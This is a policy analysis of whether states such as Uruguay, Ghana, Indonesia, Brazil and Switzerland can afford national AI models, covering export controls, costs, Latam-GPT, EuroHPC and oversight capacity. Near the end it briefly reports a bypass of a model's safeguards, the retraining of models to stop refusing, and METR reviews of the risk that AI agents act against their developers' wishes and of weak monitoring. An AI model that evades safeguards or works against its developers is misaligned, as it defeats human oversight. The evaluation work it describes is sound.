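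Uncertainty about export rules may do more damage than the wait. American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times since January 2025, and a new administration takes office in January 2029. A state that buys chips in 2027 will need to replace them around 2031, and it cannot predict what the rules will be then.

Two bills in Congress would add to the problem. The GAIN AI Act would stop chipmakers from exporting powerful chips until they had met demand in the United States. In a shortage like that of 2026, foreign ministries would be served last, which would amount to a refusal. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to include a way to verify their location, so a ministry's secret domestic system would run on hardware that reports at least where it is.

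### The exception for American companies

In the five added countries, a company with a US headquarters or parent company can import advanced chips without a licence as long as the exporter files reports, which Gayed says are monthly. He argues that this exception favours American cloud companies over foreign competitors. He seems to be right, since Amazon or Microsoft can add chips to a data centre in Jakarta at once, while the Indonesian state has to apply for a licence.

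The licence requirement also affects the packaged data centres that Nvidia sells through national telephone companies, which looked like a practical option for small states. In Thailand or Malaysia, the buyer would be a non-American telephone company, so it would need a licence even though Nvidia is the seller.

The exception does little harm to a state that wants to train a single model, because renting chips for that is cheaper than buying them, and an American company may have some nearby. The exception costs a state much more if it wants to host a large model. By the earlier estimate for a large chatbot with a million users, renting from an American company while waiting for a licence costs the state about $1.2 million a month more than running its own chips.

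There may be a security reason for the exception, since US officials can more easily inspect and punish American companies. But many governments want to escape that legal reach. In the five countries, the quickest way to get AI chips is now to let an American company own them.

### Renting abroad

A state that needs a licence to buy chips can still rent them in another country. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The November rule narrows this only for customers from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The rule therefore doesn't stop an Indonesian ministry from renting 1,560 H100s in Japan for three months.

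For customers from the embargoed countries, the limit depends on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. If the data centre's chips total more than 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, they need a licence.

The same threshold affects states that own a cluster. A state with spare capacity will want to rent it out, but it needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth, even if it imported the chips before the rule existed. Renting them half of a 1,560-chip cluster would exceed the threshold. BIS also adds up the chips in linked data centres.

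Renting computing power abroad works well for training on public text, but not for confidential government documents, which have to stay in the country. Export controls therefore affect hosting most, which is the part of a national programme that a state has the best reason to do itself. But hosting one large model for a ministry takes only a server or two, and a state can apply for the export licence well before it needs the chips.

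### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. In May 2025, when BIS announced that it was dropping the diffusion rule, it also warned companies that using Ascend chips could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. The warning rests on a broad prohibition, which Fudan's analysts describe in connection with American chips. It bars anyone who knows that an item is involved in a violation from taking part in any transaction with it, and service providers can face penalties too. American officials are unlikely to prosecute a foreign ministry, but the country's telephone company or bank might not want to take the risk.

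That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. This reversal and the UAE's removal of Huawei equipment suggest that a state that chooses Chinese chips may find it harder to buy American ones afterwards, which could cost it more than the chips save.

The technical case for training on Huawei's chips is weak. Most of the software that national teams use runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a team that switches to Huawei has to learn different tools. SK Telecom's experienced engineers began at a quarter of their planned speed on ordinary Nvidia hardware, and a new team on less familiar chips would probably do worse. Supply is also doubtful. If some of Megaspeed's chips did go to China, Chinese companies were taking considerable trouble to get Nvidia hardware, which suggests that domestic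 chips don't yet meet their needs.

Hosting is more realistic, because in packages like Zhipu's the seller has already done the difficult software work. Hosting may be good enough for a country that expects the United States to turn it down, or that already depends on Chinese networks. But it replaces one foreign supplier with another, and Beijing has begun to draft its own export controls.

### Nineteen days in June

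Chip controls are slow to take effect. If Washington stops a sale, the state can still use the chips it bought earlier. Access to a model through an API can end the same day.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

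The order was reportedly a response to a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their full hacking ability, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, the more specialised model. On June 30 the department dropped the requirement in return for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards on July 1, 19 days after the order.

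Woodward and Rogoyski point out that nobody had enforced export controls against a running model before. Under BIS's earlier opinions, a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading it had not received an export. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic and not the platforms, and most had no claim for compensation. Allies got no special treatment at first. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

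The November rule does not prevent another order like the one in June. It deletes the category created in 2025, and Gayed counts the end of controls on model weights among its main benefits. But the Commerce Department issued the June order under its general powers from a 2018 law, not under that category, and it still has those powers.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States would deny it GPS in a crisis led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the political mood better than it supports national models, because Galileo gives Europe a service comparable to GPS, while a first national model will probably be one to two years behind the frontier at release. It therefore can't replace the kind of model that Washington withdrew. Anthropic's less capable models stayed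 available throughout, so governments that used them for translation or letters lost nothing.

Selective access seems more likely than another complete shutdown. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. American companies lose money when they lose foreign customers, so they have a reason to argue against broad bans, but this did not prevent the one in June. A small state that wants the strongest models for defending its networks will need to be on the approved list, and training its own model won't put it on that list.

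Running an open-weight model on domestic servers is still the cheap way to protect everyday government work, and training a model from scratch adds little protection as long as good open models keep appearing. In the five countries where buying the servers requires a licence, a ministry that wants to own them should apply now, because it can't count on getting a licence during a crisis.

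## Which states can pay for which kind of model by 2030?

Switzerland and Brazil could pay for a new national model every 18 months until 2030, and Indonesia could probably only just afford to do the same. Uruguay and Ghana could pay for an adapted model on a single server. None of the five could afford to match frontier models. Doing so would cost about half of Brazil's public research budget every year, and more than twenty times Uruguay's.

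Training models continuously takes about 70 specialists, and the poorer countries will probably find it harder to hire and keep them than to pay for chips.

### Four years of each option

The programmes below run from January 2027 to December 2030. Over those four years, an H100-hour costs on average about $1.50 on the falling price path described earlier, $3 on the flat path and $4.30 on the scarce path.

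The hosting programme employs 15 engineers to run one very large open model for a ministry's confidential work and a small chatbot for a million daily users. The adapting programme adds a first project costing $4 million, then a team of ten that moves the work to a newer base model each year. The training programme employs 70 people throughout. It releases models in mid-2028 and at the end of 2029, and completes two-thirds of the work on another. Each final training run uses the number of GPU-hours in the middle-case budget, and the team needs only half as many trial runs after the first model. All the programmes include hosting, because people can't use a model unless it is hosted.

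To match the frontier, a state would need two training runs on the same dates. Even if growth in frontier costs slows after 2028, those runs would cost about $3.7 billion and $8.6 billion, and trial runs would at least double the total cost. The table uses one figure for all three paths because the leading companies probably spend what investors give them and train smaller models when chips cost more.

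| Four-year programme | Falling | Flat | Scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal: adapt a model and run it on one server | $10 million | $11 million | $12 million |
| Host open models | $15 million | $21 million | $26 million |
| Adapt a model and host it | $22 million | $29 million | $34 million |
| Train a model every 18 months and host it | $95 million | $140 million | $180 million |
| Match the frontier | $25 billion or more | $25 billion or more | $25 billion or more |

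The minimal row is for states that don't have enough users to fill a national chatbot's capacity. It includes the same adaptation team, five people to run the service, and one server with eight H100s, which can serve about 130,000 daily users of a small model.

By the earlier estimate, a state that spends the same on every final run would be about three years behind the frontier by the end of 2029. Under the fourth row, a state therefore gets a new model every 18 months, but each one is further behind the frontier than the last.

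### Three yardsticks

The first measure is the share of a state's yearly public research spending that a programme would take. Switzerland's national AI programme uses chip time worth $40 million to $80 million a year, or 0.5 to 1 percent of what the Swiss state spends on research. This suggests a sensible limit of about 1 percent a year, above which a programme would probably have to displace existing institutes.

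The second is cost per resident, which shows how much a large population helps. The third is a comparable public project, Singapore's SEA-LION. Its $52 million was about 0.01 percent of Singapore's annual economic output, and the table shows what the same share of output would be in other countries.

| State | People | Economic output | Public research spending per year | Budget equal to Singapore's effort | Cost per resident, adapting | Cost per resident, training |
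| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uruguay | 3.5 million | $85 billion | $0.3 billion | $8 million | $8.20 | $40 |
| Ghana | 35 million | $100 billion | $0.25 billion | $9 million | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Indonesia | 285 million | $1.4 trillion | $3 billion | $130 million | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Brazil | 213 million | $2.2 trillion | $13 billion | $210 million | $0.13 | $0.65 |
| Switzerland | 9.1 million | $950 billion | $8 billion | $90 million | $3.10 | $15 |

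The research column is the least reliable in the table. Brazil's total research spending is 1.19 percent of its economic output, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on an index of AI readiness in Latin America. That figure includes company spending, so the table counts half of it as public. The other four figures are rough estimates from the same kind of data, and Ghana's is the least certain because its last full research survey is more than ten years old. An error of a third in the research figures would change the verdict on training from scratch only for Indonesia.

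The next table gives each programme's yearly cost as a share of public research spending under the falling, flat and scarce paths, in that order.

| State | Host | Adapt and host | Train every 18 months | Match the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uruguay | 1.3 / 1.7 / 2.1% | 1.9 / 2.4 / 2.8% | 8 / 12 / 15% | 21 times the budget |
| Ghana | 1.5 / 2.1 / 2.6% | 2.2 / 2.8 / 3.4% | 9 / 14 / 18% | 25 times the budget |
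| Indonesia | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.2% | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.3% | 0.8 / 1.2 / 1.5% | twice the budget |
| Brazil | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3% | 48% |
| Switzerland | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 78% |

Chip prices change the result only for Indonesia, which stays under the 1 percent limit if chips get cheaper and goes over it if they don't. Indonesia is also borderline by the Singapore yardstick, with $130 million for a $140 million programme. Its population is large enough to justify the spending, which comes to 50 cents per resident.

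Brazil can afford every kind of model except a frontier one. Its planned upgrade of the Santos Dumont supercomputer, at about $320 million, would cost more than twice as much as four years of training and hosting. Hardware is more likely to be a problem than money, because Brazil needs an American licence to import the chips. TeleSemana reports that Brazil has 87.7 percent of the region's GPUs, but Germany's capacity is 29 times Brazil's.

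The Singapore yardstick gives Switzerland only $90 million toward the $140 million cost. But the Swiss state already owns a supercomputer, and chip time makes up more than half of that cost, so it probably needs well under $90 million in extra cash.

For Uruguay and Ghana, even hosting exceeds the limit, mostly because 15 engineers cost the same whatever the size of the country. The minimal programme costs about $2.7 million a year, which is 0.9 percent of Uruguay's research spending and 1.1 percent of Ghana's, though Ghana would pay somewhat less because most salaries there are lower. Both states can therefore afford only a small national model for a limited number of users.

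The hosting column understates the likely cost for large countries because it assumes a million daily users, a tiny share of Indonesia's population. If 5 percent of Indonesians used the small chatbot every day, renting chips at $3 an hour would cost about $24 million a year, nearly as much as the model-building part of the training programme. A large state should therefore estimate demand before it decides to train a model.

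### People

A team of 70 at an average cost of $110,000 a year accounts for $31 million of the $140 million training programme. That average is about equal to economic output per person in Switzerland, but it is 11 times output per person in Brazil, 22 times in Indonesia and almost 40 times in Ghana. A ministry that pays by civil-service scales can't offer such salaries without a special exemption, which other public employees will notice.

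Engineers who have run large training jobs cost even more. If a programme needs ten of them and pays each $300,000, that adds $1.9 million a year, which Brazil could easily afford and which would take about 0.6 percent of Uruguay's research budget. Even $300,000 may not be enough, since Lu and colleagues describe pay packages for top engineers that rival those of professional athletes.

Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) reports that most Latin American countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer countries. If a fifth of a 70-person team left each year and each replacement took six months to become useful, the programme would waste about $0.8 million a year in salaries. The lost knowledge matters more. Lu and colleagues call the result of waiting too long "capability debt", because a team learns to train models mostly by training them,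 and money spent later can't fully make up for the missing practice.

Two trends help a little with staffing. All 20 countries in the Latin American index now have master's programmes in AI, and 14 have doctorates, according to TeleSemana. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in 2025 alone, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. That may make it easier to keep people at home, although foreign companies can also hire engineers remotely in cities such as Accra.

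An adaptation team of ten is much easier to find. A university group can often supply it, as in Estonia, and the members don't need experience training models on thousands of chips. For a small state, this is probably a stronger reason to adapt an existing model than the savings on computing.

Governments that buy a model need staff too. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, warns that many governments lose their independence later, when only the supplier's staff know how to operate the system. He suggests that buyers negotiate training places for their own engineers in the contract, which costs little at signing.

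### Sharing a model: Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the main attempt by middle-income states to share a model. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads it, and 15 countries take part. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports more than 200 collaborators and 33 institutional partnerships. The model has 70 billion parameters and builds on Meta's Llama 3.1.

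Most of the publicly disclosed funding for Latam-GPT comes from Chile and a development bank. Chile's CENIA put in about $300,000, and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, committed $250,000. The first version ran on Amazon's cloud. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile is providing a supercomputer for later versions, which cost $10 million according to Rivero and $4.5 million according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The published accounts don't explain the difference, but the higher figure may include the building.

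The $550,000 budget can't be the project's full cost. *LatamGPT* (Florez 2026), a set of project slides, estimates that 128 H200 chips can train the model on 300 billion more tokens in six days, compared with 39 days to train from scratch on 2 trillion. To finish in six days, or about 18,400 GPU-hours, each chip would have to do 1,900 trillion operations per second, nearly twice its 16-bit rating. The Brazil and Mexico study has the same error. At a quarter of the rating, the run would take 46 days, or about 140,000 GPU-hours, and cost roughly $425,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is more than three-quarters of the budget, so the partner institutions must be paying most of the salaries.

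LatamGPT has had modest results so far. President Gabriel Boric of Chile launched the model on February 10, 2026, and its weights were released on May 29 under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, according to Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026). That summer its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 891 downloads. In October Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, but the project is still not a finished application for companies or the public, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

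*Local Knowledge at a Price* shows a familiar trade-off in Latam-GPT's test scores. The model scored below the Llama model it came from on every general test but one, and well behind two newer models with less than half as many parameters. It improved on a test of local knowledge, with 104,847 questions about the region's food, geography, traditions and public figures. CENIA produced that test itself, so an independent one would be more convincing.

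*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions written from Wikipedia articles about Latin American culture. PatagonIA, a second Chilean model that specialises in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0 percent of the Spanish-language questions correctly. The general-purpose Mistral Medium and Mistral Large scored 83.9 and 85.4 percent, so regional specialisation gave no clear advantage on this test. All the models did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America, which supports the complaint that led to Latam-GPT, though it doesn't show that a regional model is the remedy.

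Sharing still saves a good deal of money. If each of the 15 countries had run its own first adaptation project at the $4 million estimated earlier, the total would have been $60 million. But the countries gave up some control. A project for 15 countries starts with Spanish and Portuguese, so speakers of Quechua or Guaraní must wait. Relying on Meta's licence and Microsoft's servers limits them further. TeleSemana reports that the agreement with Microsoft doesn't specify the terms on which others may use or modify the model. Each country can still tune the released weights for its own purposes.

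Politics is the other risk. Rivero recalls that in 2009 UNASUR, a union of South American governments, announced a fibre-optic network meant to reduce reliance on routes through the United States. Nobody built it, and UNASUR collapsed in 2019. Latam-GPT depends much less on treaties, but its public budget is so small that one funder's withdrawal could stop it.

### Sharing a machine: EuroHPC

The European Union shares supercomputers but mostly lets each team choose its own model. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys the machines with EU and national money. *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (Vota, 2025) puts EuroHPC's budget at roughly $2 billion.

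LUMI, in Finland, is an example of a shared supercomputer. The EU paid about half of its cost of around €200 million, and some ten countries, including Estonia and Switzerland, paid the rest. A Finnish centre operates it. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time, and the member countries divide the other half roughly in proportion to what they paid. LUMI has been running since 2022 and has the same kind of AMD chips that the Estonian team used to adapt its models.

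Sharing a supercomputer suits small states well, because they split its cost and still make their own decisions about language, data and licence. They give up priority on the machine, so an Estonian team has to apply for time like everyone else. A research supercomputer also isn't suited to running a permanent public chatbot or handling secret files, so each state still has to pay for its own hosting.

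Sharing the cost could also bring training from scratch within reach. If ten states like Uruguay split the training programme's $118 million cost, excluding hosting, and each ran one server at home, each would pay about $3.7 million a year. That is 1.2 percent of Uruguay's research spending, compared with 12 percent without sharing. This is still slightly over the limit, and the ten governments would have to agree on languages, release dates and how the model should describe their border disputes. Brookings argues that Singapore's regional project works because it has central governance and deep resources, which Latin America mostly lacks.

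A richer state can also pay for another state's computing. According to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), the UAE's state-linked company G42 agreed in February 2026 to help build a supercomputer in India. The money is Emirati and the chips are American, but the machine stands in India and operates under Indian data rules. G42 plans to build, own and operate similar facilities for other governments. A state like Ghana could get far more computing that way than it could buy, but it would depend on machines that G42 owns.

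### Is it worth the money?

Vota argues that countries should spend on AI applications rather than on their own foundation models, because perhaps 10 percent of uses, such as military ones, need AI under national control and global models do better at the rest. His example is Intelehealth, a telemedicine platform he works with, which he says halved the time to diagnosis by fitting general models to local conditions. He is right about training frontier models, but all his cost comparisons are with those models. They are much weaker evidence against a $4 million adaptation project, which is close to what he recommends.

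*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that most countries would gain far more from using AI widely than from trying to build frontier systems. It also recommends small models that fit national needs, so the disagreement is mainly about training from scratch.

The model-building part of the training programme takes about $29 million a year. At the earlier price of $2.2 million per million daily users, the same money would give 13 million people a day access to a small commercial model. Uruguay also weakens the supporters' case. It began its first sovereign AI project only in 2026, yet TeleSemana reports that it leads the region in AI adoption among firms of every size the index measures.

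Some of the spending is symbolic. Boric said at the launch of Latam-GPT that "we're defending our identity and our right to exist", which is a large claim for a model adapted from Llama. Christoph has a useful test for such spending. He wants finance ministries to ask which objective a project serves, how much bargaining power it brings, whether the country can use that power, and what else the money could do. He would move Apertus from the sovereignty column of the Swiss budget to research or standard-setting, because its developers gave the model away and Switzerland has nothing to withhold.

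Supporters have four main replies, and they are not equally good.

The best reason for a state to build its own model is the skills its people gain. Rivero thinks the real value of Latam-GPT lies in its research networks and in practical training for hundreds of technologists. The Chilean government made the same case at the launch, according to Marca Chile (2026). Lu and colleagues add that small early projects keep open the option of building more later, as when Singapore trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters mainly to learn how to do it. But a state can get much of this practice by adapting existing models, and trained people benefit the country only if they stay.

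Language is a strong reason for a state to build its own model when no company has a reason to support that language, as with many indigenous languages, but a weak one for Spanish or Portuguese. Rivero notes that a big developer can adapt its existing models to Latin American Spanish for very little money. For indigenous languages, data may be worth more than a model. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, recorded a collection of Māori speech and licenses it on terms that keep the benefits in the community. Christoph offers this as an example for governments.

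The weakest reply is Lu and colleagues' argument that even a modest model can strengthen a country's bargaining position with its neighbours and suppliers. But Christoph seems right to object that a capability many others also have gives no leverage. Joshi finds that the UAE gained influence in Washington by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms, and its own models seem to have mattered less. Countries with spare power, water and land for data centres probably have more to trade than countries with a 70-billion-parameter model.

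Insurance against a cut-off is a good reason to keep weights and servers at home. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to have two independent suppliers plus an open model as a fallback, and to practise switching to it regularly. This supports the hosting programme, which costs about a seventh as much as training. A state that also wants protection in case good open models stop being available can pay for that protection in stages. Christoph suggests small bets, each with a date on which the government renews or closes it.

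A ministry can also waste money on a small project, so cheap projects need testing as much as expensive ones do. Lu and colleagues report that New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down after it gave unreliable advice.

On balance, the sceptics are right about Uruguay and Ghana training models from scratch, but mostly wrong about adapting existing ones. Training is reasonable for Brazil as a research and skills programme, at 0.3 percent of public research spending, provided that it doesn't take money from the public services meant to use the model. Indonesia should probably keep adapting existing models and put the savings into hosting.

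### Forecasts for 2030

Every forecast below except the sixth resolves on December 31, 2030. The probabilities are judgements based on the estimates above, and the last column lists the assumption that most affects each one. "Large" means a final training run of at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale of DeepSeek V3.

Brazil can pay for its own model, but its forecast is lower than its budget would suggest because it must also get the chips, assemble a team and decide against adapting a better open model for a twentieth of the price. Singapore had the money and the experience, yet it switched to adapting open models after one version. The forecast total of from-scratch projects starts from the 21 that CNAS counted in mid-2026 and assumes slower growth than in the 18 months before.

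| Forecast | Probability | Assumption that matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No small state, and no middle-income state except China and India, has a model within six months of the best closed one on Epoch AI's benchmark index | 95–98% | A frontier run still costs billions of dollars |
| Switzerland has released another language model trained from scratch since Apertus 1.5 | 75–88% | The Swiss programme keeps its time on Alps |
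| Brazil has released a large state-funded model trained from scratch | 30–50% | Washington grants the licences, or Brazil rents abroad |
| The newest state-backed Indonesian model still builds on a foreign base | 70–85% | Good open models keep appearing |
| Neither Uruguay nor Ghana has trained a large model from scratch on its own | 95–98% | No foreign donor pays for one |
| Latam-GPT releases a model with new weights by the end of 2028 | 50–70% | Somebody replaces Microsoft's credits after February 2027 |
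| Latam-GPT has released new weights during 2030 | 30–50% | Its funding survives changes of government |
| CNAS lists at least 40 national models trained from scratch | 65–80% | CNAS keeps counting by the same rules |
| A one-year contract for an H100's worth of computing costs $3 an hour or less | 65–80% | Demand from AI agents grows no faster than chip supply |

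## Do national models give a state more capacity to oversee AI?

A national model adds a little oversight capacity, mostly over systems that few people use. Building or adapting a model gives a country engineers who have seen models fail, and sometimes chips to test them on. That helps the state examine its own model and open-weight ones. But a national model gives the state no legal power over the closed foreign models that most people use, and no access to their internals. Though South Korea has several capable models of its own, nearly 23 million South Koreans still used ChatGPT in February.

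A state that mainly wants oversight would do better to pay a dozen people to test other developers' models, at about $2 million a year, than to train its own at about $29 million.

### What oversight consists of

A state's capacity to oversee AI consists of legal authority, access to the system, people with test methods, and compute. A state can easily have one of these without the others.

Legal authority is the power to demand documents, order a test, fine a company or take a product off the market. Woodward and Rogoyski include the legal power to audit deployed systems among the kinds of sovereignty a state can attain without frontier models. They call its cost modest because the work is mainly legal and institutional.

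What a tester can learn about a model depends on their level of access. A tester who buys API access sees what any customer sees, with the vendor's safeguards on, and the results may no longer apply once the vendor updates the model. A tester with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which shows what it could do if misused, and can keep the same version for years. Training data helps explain why a model behaves as it does, and the developer's internal records show whether its safeguards and monitoring work in practice.

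People who know how to test models write the questions, work out how to get a model's best performance, and judge whether a score is meaningful.

Compute is usually the cheapest part of testing an AI model, and a test team doesn't need a national cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt by an AI model at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65, so a hundred attempts would cost £6,500. Renting 16 B200 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, costs about $152 an hour at late-November prices, or $26,000 for a week of non-stop testing. By comparison, training a model of DeepSeek V3's size takes about 1,560 H100s for three months.

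The table shows what each kind of spending adds for the three kinds of system a state might want to examine.

| What the state pays for | Its own model | Open-weight models | Closed foreign models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | Data, weights, records, skilled staff | Skilled staff and perhaps chips | Some test skills |
| Adapting an open model | Weights and the added data; the base's data is usually missing | Skilled staff, fewer of them | Some test skills |
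| Hosting a foreign model unchanged | Nothing, as there is no national model | Weights, usage logs, a fixed version, chips | Nothing |
| A public test unit | Outside testers, if the builders cooperate | Thorough tests | Tests through the API; more only by agreement or law |
| A law with enforcement staff | Power over the builders | Power over local users and hosts, but not over copies abroad | Power to demand documents and access, if the market is big enough |

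Training a model from scratch costs about $50 million more than adapting an existing one, and for oversight it mainly gives the state better access to a single model, its own.

A state that hosts a model also decides what the model may connect to. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute a substantial share of near-term AI hacking risk to poor deployment and containment. But any organisation can practise containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model.

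### What builders learn

In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli (2026) makes the general case for building skills at home. Belli defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, and warns that a state using open technology without people who can modify or audit it risks "passive dependency".

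Building or adapting a model trains such people. An engineer who has seen a model lose its English skills without obvious signs, as the Indian team did, is less likely to accept a vendor's single benchmark score. Adaptation teams also learn which prompts, tools and extra training most improve a model's performance, a skill evaluators need to find the limit of what a model can do. Engineers can learn most of this by adapting an existing model, without building a new one.

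Evaluators need some expertise that building a model doesn't provide. It takes security researchers and biologists to judge whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid or grow a pathogen, and a team doesn't gain their knowledge by making a good Estonian chatbot.

National teams can probably contribute most by writing tests for their own languages, because few others will. Lu and colleagues warn that translating and localising test questions takes a lot of human expertise and is hard to automate. Developers often have a strong model grade the answers, but a model that can grade answers in Lao must already be good at Lao, which Lu and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

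Even so, such a test is cheap compared with a model. Writing 1,000 questions at two hours each, including a check by another native speaker, would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year, and cost about $110,000 at the average salary used so far. If a model answers 70 percent of the questions correctly, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The state can then run the same test on every model sold in the country, including closed ones.

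### Apertus as an auditable model

Switzerland's Apertus best supports the claim that a national model makes oversight easier. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, its developers published the model's weights, data preparation scripts, training code, intermediate versions and test software.

The developers removed from the training text all pages from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to keep out, including pages collected before the request. They also filtered out personal details and toxic text. During training, they left a small share of tokens out of the error calculation, which makes it much harder for the model to reproduce long passages word for word.

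An auditor can check most of this. A newspaper that has blocked crawlers can search the training text for its articles. A data protection office can rerun the filter on a sample and count the phone numbers that got through. To test for memorisation, an auditor can give the model the opening lines of a document in the training text and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word.

Published training data also helps in interpreting test scores. A model trained on the test questions will score too high, and an auditor can search Apertus's training data for them. If a fully open model scores low, an outside researcher could also find out whether the survey report behind most of the Nigerian test's answers was missing from the training text, or was included but the model failed to learn its numbers, which outsiders can't do with an ordinary open-weight model.

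The audit has limits. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so auditors have to search and sample. Repeating the training run to confirm that the published recipe produces the published model would cost $18 million to $35 million in chip time. Even perfect data records don't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Apertus is also open to everyone. A university in Accra can audit it for the price of some storage and a rented server, and can audit the American model OLMo 3 in much the same way. Any regulator can learn from the model Switzerland paid for, so auditability is a good reason to fund the first few fully open models but a poor reason to keep funding more once those exist.

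The Swiss project may help regulators most as a precedent. Lu and colleagues, one of whom helped to lead it, describe the Swiss approach as "standards-setting". If a company claims that nobody could document a large model's training data, a regulator can point to the Swiss model, whose developers did. The project is stronger evidence that such documentation is possible than that it is commercially feasible, since the Swiss team had no competitors to protect its methods from.

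### Have national teams moved into public evaluation?

National model projects have contributed tools for overseeing AI more clearly than they have contributed staff. Singapore's SEA-LION team had to write a set of tests, SEA-HELM, which includes long conversations in Malay and Tagalog and which developers can run on any model. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama.

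AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, built the Hindi model Airavata and MILU, the test of knowledge in Indian languages that the Indian adaptation team used to measure its gains. Neither required training a large model from scratch.

South Korea's experience offers little support for the idea that national models help a state oversee AI. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, and its first director was a university professor of information security. The teams in the national model contest belong to companies such as LG and SK Telecom, which can pay engineers far more than a public institute can.

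These cases suggest that a national programme can leave behind useful language tests. They are weak evidence that it supplies a state with evaluators.

### Testing models that other people built

The best-known public evaluators don't build the models they test. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model. For comparison, they tested leading closed American models with some safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do. A small state could repeat the Kimi tests on two rented servers. Even with its own national model, it couldn't repeat the tests of the American models, because ordinary API customers can't switch those safeguards off.

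The work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how heavily oversight depends on access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn without METR announcing it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, checked Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. They worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they called the evidence "far from adequate for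 confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version. Nearly every government had only the public version.

That review was lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither, though METR made small changes after the company's comments. In mid-October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's.

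Two METR reports followed on November 5, both about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information was confidential and could speed up its competitors. With more access, METR learned more but could publish less of its evidence, so a ministry in Uruguay can read the conclusions but cannot check them.

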